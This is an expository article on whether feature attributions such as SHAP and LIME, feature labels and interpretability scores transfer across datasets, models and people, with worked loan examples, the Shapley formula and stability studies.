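# Do interpretability estimates transfer between people and datasets, and what are the risks of personalised explanations?

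## What interpretability estimates are, and what transfer means

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people. A model takes inputs, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. Interpretability methods produce claims about how it does so. Some put a number on each input to show how much it mattered, some label a component inside the model with a concept, and some grade a whole model on how easy it is to understand. An interpretability estimate is any such number, label or grade that someone offers as a fact about the model.

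Every interpretability estimate comes from particular data, and many also come from particular people. A researcher may compute the influence of income from one bank's customer data, or ask a few dozen students which of two formulas is easier to follow. An estimate transfers if it also holds for other customers or other readers. Some developers now fit explanations to the individual user instead. These personalised explanations may take on the user's biases or make an opaque model look better justified than it is.

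### Readable models and added explanations

Some models are intrinsically interpretable, meaning they are simple enough to read directly and need no separate explanation. Examples include short formulas, small decision trees and rule lists. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool widely used in the US justice system that uses more than 130 factors.

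COMPAS is a black-box model, meaning that nobody outside the company can inspect it to understand how it works. Rudin says a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as with most deep neural networks, or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS seems to be a black box only because it is secret, since its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it.

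Black-box models are usually explained "post hoc", by a second procedure run after training. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a complex one needs a simpler "explanation model" to approximate it. Rudin objects to this approximation. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any other explanation must sometimes be wrong, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. Rudin therefore wants high-stakes decisions to use models that are interpretable from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, do not accept on trust that a model is interpretable. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that set how strongly it draws on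 each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

### One loan decision, explained twice

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, and the slightly older LIME are two of the best-known post-hoc methods. To see how they work, suppose a bank's model predicts an applicant's risk of default from their income, existing debt and years in their current job. The model predicts a 35% risk for one applicant, and the bank refuses the loan. The average predicted risk across the bank's past customers is 20%.

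SHAP divides the 15-point gap between the average and this applicant among the three inputs. It starts from the average prediction, with nothing known about the applicant, then reveals the inputs one at a time and measures how far each moves the prediction. It usually fills in the hidden inputs with values from past customers and averages the model's outputs. The order can matter, because revealing the low income might add 13 points if the years in the job are still hidden, but only 11 if they are already known. SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders, following a rule from cooperative game theory known as the Shapley value. Suppose the result is +12 points for income, +5 for debt and −2 for years in the job. These add up to 15, as the method guarantees.

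The past customers serve here as reference data, the set of cases against which the method compares the applicant. The choice of reference data can change the size of an input's contribution, and even its sign. Suppose the model adds one percentage point of risk for every $1,000 of debt, whatever the other inputs are. The applicant owes $9,000 and the average past customer owes $4,000, which gives the +5. If the applicant is compared instead with customers who owe $12,000 on average and are otherwise the same, the contribution of debt becomes −3. The debt now counts in the applicant's favour, although the model and its prediction have not changed. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the gap meets three reasonable conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this proof does not settle what to use as the model's output when some inputs are missing.

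*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's prediction for a single case. LIME generates many variants of the application with some entries altered and runs the bank's model on all of them. It then fits a small linear model to the results, using a limited number of inputs and giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The result might be that, for applications much like this one, income and debt drive the predicted risk and years in the job hardly matter. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the explanation is accurate for cases similar to the one explained. An input that matters a great deal to this applicant may matter little across all applicants, and vice versa.

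SHAP and LIME can give different explanations for the same refusal even when both work correctly. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) treats such disagreement as expected, since the two methods rest on different assumptions.

### Attributions, meanings and scores

What SHAP and LIME produce is a feature attribution: a number for each input saying how much it contributed to one prediction or, averaged, to many. ("Feature" is the field's word for an input, and also for a pattern that a network has learned.)

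A feature meaning is the concept researchers assign to a neuron, or to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity. If the bank used a neural network, someone might find a neuron that activates on applications from people who recently lost a job, and label it "job loss". Other methods describe a model's internal state in whole phrases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses one such description, of a model deciding to soften bad news, and warns that it is highly plausible but could still be wrong about what the model is doing.

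An interpretability score is a number that estimates how understandable a model is, either in general or to one person. The crudest scores count a model's parts, so a formula with six components is rated more interpretable than one with nineteen. More ambitious scores are learned from people's judgements.

Evidence about one of these does not settle another. An attribution can come out the same on every run and still confuse the person who receives it. Bove and colleagues therefore separate failures of the system from failures that arise in the user. Even when the model is accurate and the explanation correct, people misread the explanation or find that it answers a question they did not ask. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a SHAP explanation that is incoherent to a rejected applicant without technical training, though its numbers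 may be sound. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, while lay people would be more comfortable with a few weighted inputs. A single interpretability score for the network would therefore be wrong for at least one of these groups.

### Transfer to new data and to new people

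An estimate transfers if it stays correct or useful when someone applies it to a different dataset or a different person.

The natural test of whether an attribution transfers to new data is whether the inputs keep the same ranking by size. This test is lenient because it ignores sign. In the loan example, income ranks first, debt second and years in the job third under both sets of reference data, even though debt changes sign. Anyone who plans to act on an attribution needs the signs to stay the same as well. A feature meaning transfers if the same label still fits. For example, the "job loss" unit should respond to job loss in another bank's applications too, and not to a phrase that the first bank's clerks often used. A score transfers if it still picks the model that people find easier when the models come from a new problem.

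An attribution that changes has not necessarily failed. Some methods involve random sampling, and Martens and colleagues describe an approximate SHAP explanation that identifies different inputs as important when it runs twice on the same application. This variation has to be measured before concluding that the data caused a change. The model may also behave differently on the new cases, in which case a correct attribution should change too. If the bank retrains, many different models may predict about equally well (a Rashomon set), each with its own attributions.

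Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, nearly always in the atheism class. The attribution looks right for that model on that collection. It was useful because it exposed a reliance on words that would not help the classifier with posts from elsewhere.

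Transfer between people is a different question, because the +12 for income is the same number for every reader but may help some more than others. The explanation transfers if it improves different people's understanding by about the same amount. For example, if it helps a loan officer predict what the model will do with the next application, it should help an applicant about as much. A score transfers if a second person has the same preference between two models as the first. A feature meaning transfers if two people who look at the same evidence about a unit settle on the same concept.

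### What gets fitted to the user

A personalised explanation is one whose model, content or wording is chosen for the person who receives it. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, distinguish three properties of an explanation that can be adapted to the reader: its complexity, the information it includes, and its presentation. Their scheme mostly takes the model as given, but the model can be personalised too.

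Personalisation goes furthest when the user's judgements shape the model itself. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, built a system that searches for formulas to predict house prices or credit risk while the user repeatedly picks the more interpretable of two candidates. The search then favours formulas like the ones the user picks. Two users can therefore end up with formulas that use different inputs and make different predictions, so what one user learns from reading their formula may not be true of the other's.

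Personalising the content of an explanation means selecting what to show without changing the model. Schneider and Handali imagine a system that explains a diagnosis through similar past patients and shows a paediatrician children instead of adults. That seems harmless and probably helpful, but selection can also mislead when every statement is true. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a rejected applicant is told that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a much smaller loan would have secured approval. The lender deliberately withholds a second explanation, that she would have got the loan if she were a man, so she doesn't learn that the model's decision depended on her sex.

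Wording is the shallowest level. If one applicant reads "your debt raised the estimated risk by five points" and another reads a more casual version, both are told the same thing about the model, as long as the rewriting preserves the facts. This needs checking when a language model does the rewriting. *PONTE* (2026), a system that adapts the style of an explanation to the user's feedback, includes separate modules to verify that the numbers still match and that nothing has been left out.

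Presentation can still affect how much a reader takes in. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) changed only the order of six sentences about a recommended film, exhibition, workshop or concert. The 122 participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed what each of them had emphasised in earlier written answers, and 66.0% when it was derived from another participant. They answered from memory, and the questions were about the outing, not how a recommender system works. The result therefore supports fitting the order of an explanation to its reader, but it does not show that anyone understood a model better.

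### Faithful, convincing, liked, understood

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. It is convincing, or "plausible" in the technical literature, if people find it believable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two must be kept separate, and that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would need to know how the model worked, and if they knew that they would not need the explanation.

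An explanation can match a model's predictions without showing how the model makes them. Rudin describes a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race, even though the black box does not use race.

Better user performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Researchers instead test faithfulness by, for example, deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing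 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that all such tests are proxies and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept degrees of faithfulness, since they expect no method to pass every test.

The gap is a problem for language models because their explanations are fluent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its own wrong answer persuasive.

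Similarly, what people like can differ from what they understand. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs with help from a simulated AI. Participants preferred and trusted the explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but they were better at catching its mistakes when it showed them similar meals instead.

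In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. After each attempt, one group got informative explanations, one got empty ones that only sounded like explanations, and one got none. Both kinds of explanation satisfied people equally. On a later test without help, the informative group earned higher bonuses than either of the other groups. It also made smaller errors than the group with empty explanations, but its advantage in raw error over the group with no explanations was not statistically significant. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also reports better scores from useful explanations but no significant difference in ratings.

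These results limit what a score learned from choices can mean. The students in the study by Virgolin and colleagues said which formula they found more interpretable, but they did not know what the variables stood for, and nobody tested whether they could work out a formula's output. If a second student makes the same choices, a preference has transferred, possibly without either student understanding the formula.

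## Theory: why attributions depend on the data and the model

SHAP defines feature attributions by an exact formula that includes both the reference data and the model. Changing either can therefore alter the attributions without any error, and one can derive much of the effect from the formula.

### The Shapley formula and the linear case

Take a model $f$ with $d$ inputs and an applicant $x$. For any group $S$ of the inputs, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the reference data. This $v$ is the value function. The attribution of input $i$ is

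$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. The square bracket is the change in the average output when input $i$ is revealed after those in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With three inputs it is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second.

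For a linear model, $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, the sum collapses. Revealing input $i$ replaces its reference mean $\mu_i$ with the applicant's value $x_i$ and leaves every other term alone. The bracket is therefore $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ whichever inputs came before, and since the fractions add up to 1,

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i).$$

Suppose a bank computes a credit score as 2 × income − 3 × debt, in some convenient units, and a higher score is better. An applicant with income 5 and debt 2 scores 4. The bank could compare this applicant with either of two populations:

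| Reference data | Average score | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A (mean income 4, mean debt 1) | 5 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Population B (mean income 7, mean debt 4) | 2 | −4 | +6 | +2 |

Both attributions change sign between the two rows, although the model and the applicant are the same. The applicant earns and owes more than the average member of A, but less than the average member of B. The weights stay the same, so one more unit of debt lowers the applicant's score by 3 points whichever reference the bank uses.

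Some researchers object to this dependence on the average. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, a model adds two inputs, each either 1 or 2, and both equal 2 in the case to be explained. If the value 2 is rarer for the first input, that input gets the larger attribution, even though the model treats the two alike. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this result. They argue that attributions are supposed to explain why the output differs from the average, and that an unusual value accounts for more of that difference than a common one, while a value exactly at its mean accounts for none.

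### Choosing the reference data

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that replacing hidden inputs with zeros, means or medians can fundamentally shift the attributions. An all-black image may be a tolerable stand-in for "no image", but no income value is similarly neutral.

The choice of reference case matters even more when inputs interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a minimal example, a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both inputs are 0 in the reference case, each gets 1/2 of the credit, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. If the first is 1 and the second is 0 in the reference case, the second gets all the credit.

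The choice of reference data matters less when the candidates are similar. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as a design detail, arguing that it has negligible effect when the two have the same distribution. The linear formula supports this. Shifting an input's mean changes its attribution by the size of the shift times the weight, and two large samples from one population have nearly equal means. *RelShap* also cites work on deliberate manipulation, in which skewed reference data substantially distorts SHAP's output.

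Cases far from the applicant can also affect the attributions. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, built an artificial medical example with two measurements, X1 and X2, and three groups of patients: 1,000 in group A and 5,000 each in B and C. In the first dataset, every patient's outcome is X1 + 0.2 × X2. In the second, groups A and B follow the same rule, but the outcome in group C is X1 − 0.05 × X1 × X2. The researchers trained a neural network on each dataset and explained its prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where the rule had not changed. SHAP gave X2 a positive attribution for the first dataset and a negative one for the second. The sign also changed when they replaced the networks with the exact formulas, so training error did not cause the change.

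Gajewski and colleagues regard this as a flaw in SHAP, but whether it is one depends on what the doctor wants to know. Group C makes up almost half the patients, so it is relevant to why this patient's prediction differs from the average, but not to what would happen if the patient's X2 rose slightly.

Their alternative, VARSHAP, varies the inputs slightly around the patient's values and measures how much the output's variance falls when each input is held fixed. For a linear model whose inputs are varied independently, the size of each input's attribution is its squared weight times the variance of its variation. In the loan example, with a variance of 1 for both inputs, the attributions are 4 for income and 9 for debt under either population. But squaring the weights removes their sign, so the attributions don't show that income raises the score and debt lowers it. The method also still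 depends partly on the population, because it scales the variation to each input's spread in the training data.

LIME also gave steadier attributions for this patient. But in a second test, where the outcome was the absolute value of X1 + X2, LIME assigned substantial importance to a third input that had no effect on the outcome. SHAP and VARSHAP assigned that input almost no importance.

### Correlated inputs

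So far the hidden inputs have taken values from all the reference customers. That is the interventional version of SHAP, also known as the marginal version. The conditional version uses only customers who match the applicant on the inputs already revealed. If the applicant's income is 5, it fills in debt from people whose income is also 5. Writing $X$ for a random reference customer and $\bar S$ for the inputs outside $S$, the two value functions are

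$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

They give the same result when the inputs are independent, and in general they differ when the inputs are correlated.

Janzing and colleagues show the difference between the interventional and conditional versions with a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the interventional version gives the first input 1/2 and the second 0. The conditional version gives each 1/4, because anyone who learns the second input also learns the first. Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result a mistake. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, and that the interventional version imitates changing one input by hand while leaving the others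 as they were. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional version and used the interventional one as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the correct one.

The interventional version, however, explains that case by running the model on a first input of 1 and a second of 0, a combination that never occurs. A model trained on real data may behave erratically on such inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) presents the choice between the two versions as a dilemma, because the conditional version avoids impossible combinations but requires a further model of how the inputs relate to each other, and that model may be wrong.

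Not everyone agrees that crediting an unused input is a defect. An auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination may want to know whether sex carries information about the decisions, even if the model receives only proxies for it. The conditional version can reveal this, but it can't show by itself whether the model uses sex directly.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version for cases where one input affects another in the real world. For instance, a higher income might lead someone to borrow more. This version counts the effect through debt as part of income's total effect and reports the direct and indirect parts separately. The analyst has to supply assumptions about which inputs cause which.

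Interventional and conditional attributions transfer differently. For a linear model, interventional attributions depend on the reference data only through the means, while conditional attributions also depend on the correlations. In the example by Janzing and colleagues, the conditional attribution of the unused input falls from 1/4 to 0 if the two inputs become independent, even though each input's mean stays at 1/2.

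Neither version of SHAP measures how strongly an input is associated with the outcome in the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model remove noise from another input. For example, one sensor might record a signal plus background noise, while another records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so both versions of SHAP assign importance to the second sensor. This correctly describes the model, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude that the noise is related to the outcome.

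### What an attribution cannot reveal about a model

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved that using an input's attribution to infer the effect of a small change in that input can be no better than guessing. A user who reads that debt contributed −3, for example, will probably assume that a little less debt would raise the score. The theorems assume that the attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the gap between the output and the average output. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of one input each, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

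The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of models, meaning that a model's behaviour can change near one case without changing everywhere. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and neural networks meet it easily.

A model with one input is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the applicant's debt is 2 and no customer in the reference data has a debt between 1 and 3. In one model the score falls as debt passes through 2, and in another it rises. Both models give the applicant a score of 4, and they differ only for debts between 1 and 3, so they agree on the score of every reference customer. Completeness then fixes the attribution of debt as 4 minus the average reference score, which is the same for both models. The attribution alone therefore doesn't show whether more debt would raise or lower the applicant's score. If some reference customers do have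 debts close to 2, changing the score curve elsewhere can restore the average. With several inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each one separately.

Suppose an analyst uses a rule to guess the direction from the attribution, and the rule gives the answer "falls" with probability $p$ for this number. The analyst is right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the analyst guessed without seeing the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing a model's behaviour near a case, finding inputs it relies on spuriously, and recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change to get a different decision.

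This worst-case result shows that SHAP offers no guarantee across all models in a rich class, but it does not establish how often models trained on real data resemble the pair above.

Linear models are an exception because their slope is the same everywhere. Anyone who knows that the credit score is linear can recover the weight of debt by dividing its attribution by the applicant's distance from the mean. This gives −3/1 under population A and +6/(−2) under population B, both equal to −3. The gradient, which is the model's slope at the applicant's exact position, is also reliable for very small changes because it measures their effect directly. The most practical solution is to run the model again with debts of 1.9 and 2.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what the user needs to know, because repeated queries like these can then outperform more complex attribution methods.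 Their theorems do not cover conditional SHAP.

### Many models that predict equally well

Retraining raises a separate problem. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) defines a Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class whose loss, a measure of prediction error, is at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times that of a reference model, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If the reference model's loss is 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%, the set includes every model in the class with a loss of up to 0.21. It is usually impossible to list the whole set. Even the class of decision trees of depth 4 on ten yes-or-no inputs contains more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees, including both good and bad ones.

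Models in a Rashomon set can use different inputs to reach the same predictions. Return to the credit score, and suppose that every customer's debt equals their income minus 3, as it does for the applicant and for the averages of populations A and B. Then three quite different formulas give every customer the same score. Against population A, their attributions are:

| Model | Applicant's score | Interventional (income, debt) | Conditional (income, debt) |
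|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × income − 3 × debt | 4 | +2, −3 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| 9 − income | 4 | −1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| 6 − debt | 4 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

No test on these customers could reveal which formula the bank uses, but the interventional attributions can, because they differ even in whether income counts for or against the applicant. The conditional attributions are identical for all three models because they depend only on outputs for cases that actually occur. They therefore transfer perfectly, but they give debt half the credit in a model that does not contain it. If the applicant's income rose by 1 while the debt stayed the same, the score would rise by 2, fall by 1 or not change, depending on the formula.

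Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of their overall importance in a model can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, a different sense from that in the previous theorems. For example, suppose that income and debt are collinear, and that of two equally good models, one relies more on income and the other more on debt. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and debt first for the other, so it can't be stable unless it declares a tie, which would make it incomplete. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

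They also derived how unevenly importance can be split between two correlated inputs. In gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of small decision trees, the input the model uses first gets about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this factor is about 5, even if the two inputs are equally informative. They propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. The average is a stable account of what models of this kind tend to use, but it is less help to an applicant whom one particular model refused, unless the bank also makes its decisions with the average of all the models.

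The earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from a method that is both complete and linear. Caraker and colleagues misread it as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

A bank can also switch to another type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets: three varieties of gradient boosting, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability). The study kept only the test cases that all five models put in the same class, 68.3% on average. It then used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to compare how SHAP ranked the inputs for each pair of models.

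In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. Pairs of tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. On the COMPAS data, prior convictions were the main factor for defendants whom XGBoost, one of the boosting models, classed as high-risk. When logistic regression classed the same defendants as high-risk, the main factor was age. On census data used to predict income, sex was among the top three inputs for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so the result of a fairness audit could depend on which model the auditor explained.

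The linear formula predicts part of this. In a linear model, the attribution of education never depends on experience. A tree-based model can learn that education pays off more for experienced workers, in which case the attribution of education does depend on experience.

The study's title is overstated, though. Its models predict the same class but not necessarily the same probability. One may put a defendant's risk at 51% and another at 95%, so their attributions ought to differ. The study also used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for logistic regression. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the tree algorithm has two versions that treat correlated inputs differently, so some of the difference in attributions may come from the explanation method.

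Thackshanaramana emphasises a control experiment on 20 datasets, with the training data held fixed. Attributions from pairs of XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But the study's main comparison used XGBoost's default settings, which use all the data for every tree, so changing the seed has almost no effect. The control probably compared each model with a copy of itself. Tree-based models that were actually different agreed only moderately, and pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552. The type of model matters, but it does not determine the attributions by itself.

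### When a changed attribution is a wrong one

An attribution can change even if neither the old one nor the method was wrong. Suppose the applicant comes back a year later with the same income and debt, and the bank's report now gives debt +6 instead of −3. This could have happened in four different ways.

The bank may have compared the applicant with a different group of people. In that case, both numbers are right, but for different comparisons. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the same point in statistical terms, showing that changing the background data changes the quantity SHAP estimates.

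Or the bank's customers may really have changed, from something like population A to something like population B. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the new figure now reflects a real change, because the applicant's debt has become low by the standards of current customers. The old figure is still correct for last year. If the bank had kept last year's customers as its reference, the attribution would have stayed at −3. But a stable attribution is not evidence that the model is still accurate. The attribution would also have stayed at −3 if debt had become a much weaker predictor of default, because the model would still subtract 3 points per unit.

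A third possibility is that the bank retrained the model. If 9 − income replaced the original formula, the attribution of debt against population A would go from −3 to 0, and again both figures would be correct. The applicant refused under the old model needs the old figure. Any claim that went beyond the model, such as that debt makes people default, fails in this case.

The fourth cause is sampling noise, the only cause that makes the computed attribution differ from its exact value. The exact formula requires the value function for every possible group of inputs, which means over a million groups for 20 inputs, so software usually samples the groups. It often samples the reference customers as well. Suppose debt has a standard deviation of 3 in population A and the bank draws 100 customers at random. Its estimate of the mean debt will typically be off by about 0.3, which makes the attribution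 off by about 0.9 when the exact value is −3. Four times as many customers would halve the error. This noise can be small compared with the effects of the other causes. In Thackshanaramana's tests, the variance between repeated runs on one model was at most 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models.

An analyst with access to the system can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Rerunning the same explanation with new random samples shows the noise. Changing only the reference data shows the effect of the comparison, and changing only the model shows the effect of retraining. No attribution can show whether the population has really changed, so the analyst has to examine the customers themselves. Banks tend to retrain on recent customers and then use those same customers as the reference, which mixes three of the causes at once.

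Defenders of SHAP reply that the first cause is harmless as long as the report states its reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, treats dependence on a stated baseline as correct behaviour and proposes a ten-item checklist of assumptions for researchers to report. The reply succeeds on correctness, because "Debt contributed +6 compared with population B" is true regardless of who reads it or what the bank does next.

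It helps the applicant less. A lender that wanted to seem lenient about debt could still choose population B as the reference and say so openly. The applicant also has to understand what the comparison means. Someone who took the +6 as a reason to borrow more would lose 3 points for every extra unit of debt.

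## Measurements: do attributions and feature meanings hold on new data?

SHAP's random sampling alone can change how the inputs rank, so a difference between two datasets is informative only if it exceeds this noise.

### Explaining the same case five times

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues measured the noise on four datasets, two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes. They trained several types of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They kept each model fixed and explained every test case five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 training cases as the reference data, which gave ten pairs of explanations per case.

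They compared each pair using three measures. Distance is the square root of the squared differences between the two explanations' attributions, summed over all inputs. Jaccard distance compares only the three inputs with the largest attributions, whatever their sign. It is 0 if both runs have the same top three, 0.5 if one input differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. Rank-biased overlap compares the whole rankings but gives more weight to the top.

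The explanations looked stable when measured by distance, since almost no pair was further apart than a threshold the researchers derived from randomly generated attributions. But for FT-Transformer, the top three inputs changed in 24% of pairs on the income data, 28% on a German credit dataset, 30% on the diabetes data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers.

Both results can be true because attributions are often close together. Suppose the third and fourth inputs have attributions of 0.042 and 0.038. If the next run gives 0.039 and 0.041, the top three inputs change, but the distance between the runs is only about 0.004. The distance threshold was also generous. For a model with ten inputs, the researchers' formula gives a threshold of about 0.12. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random samples were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used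 all the training data.

One applicant in the German data had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk. In one of five runs, the top three inputs were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. No input made the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is an extreme case, though. For the median applicant in the same data, three inputs made the top three in at least four runs.

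The most important input was also fairly stable on the small datasets, differing in 4.4% of pairs on the German data and 5.9% on the diabetes data. On Give Me Some Credit, it differed in 42.9% of pairs. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset had serious payment trouble, and the researchers suggest that the order of inputs changes easily when attributions are small and close together.

Larger reference samples make the top three more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three changed in 49% of pairs with 100 reference cases and in 19% with 1,600. But even with 100, explaining each of the 9,000 test cases just once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

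A fix that needs less computation is to summarise the training data with 100 representative points, using a clustering method called k-means. Repeated runs then agree closely, but their explanation can differ from the one based on the full data, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that an explanation is right. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples.

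Comparisons between hospitals mostly use average importance, the mean size of an input's attribution across all patients. This is much less noisy than a single patient's explanation. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* repeated its SHAP calculations with five random seeds and two sizes of reference sample. The resulting rankings of average importance had Spearman correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

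### Retraining without new data

Retraining usually adds more variation. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) trained several types of model to predict how a shipment would travel, 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The linear model's SHAP rankings of all 47 inputs had an average correlation of 0.917 between seeds, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree-based models.

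When only the top five inputs were compared, the tree-based models were more consistent than a small neural network. They scored 0.80 and 0.76, on a scale where 1 means the same five inputs and 0.67 means one differs. The neural network scored 0.38, so two of its versions typically shared two or three of their top five. The tree-based models had many inputs with almost no importance, whose order changed at random. This lowered the correlation for the whole ranking without affecting the top five.

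*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the most and least important inputs mostly kept their ranks across 100 models of credit card default, while several inputs with average ranks between 24 and 37 shifted more. Overall agreement was still high, at 0.98 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. These shifts may not matter much to a bank that reports only the main reasons for a decision.

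Correlated inputs also make the ranking of the most important features unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a well-known breast cancer dataset and compared the importance of two measurements of cell size, perimeter and area, whose correlation is 0.98. Their order flipped in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Published studies had reported this order as stable.

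When a dataset has many inputs and few patients, the features ranked most important can change with the choice of training patients, even if the predictions stay accurate. In *RoSHAP* (2026), Xiang, Shi and colleagues split a set of gene data into training and test patients in three different ways. All three models classified the test patients' cancers perfectly, but the top three genes differed substantially between models. A laboratory that used one of these rankings to pick genes to study might have picked others after a different split.

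Larger clinical datasets can give steadier results. *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) compared an ordinary neural network with one trained to agree with models from resampled data. The SHAP correlation between the two was 0.894 for 40,830 heart attack patients and 0.965 for 4,434 participants in the Framingham Heart Study. The Framingham dataset was smaller but also had fewer inputs.

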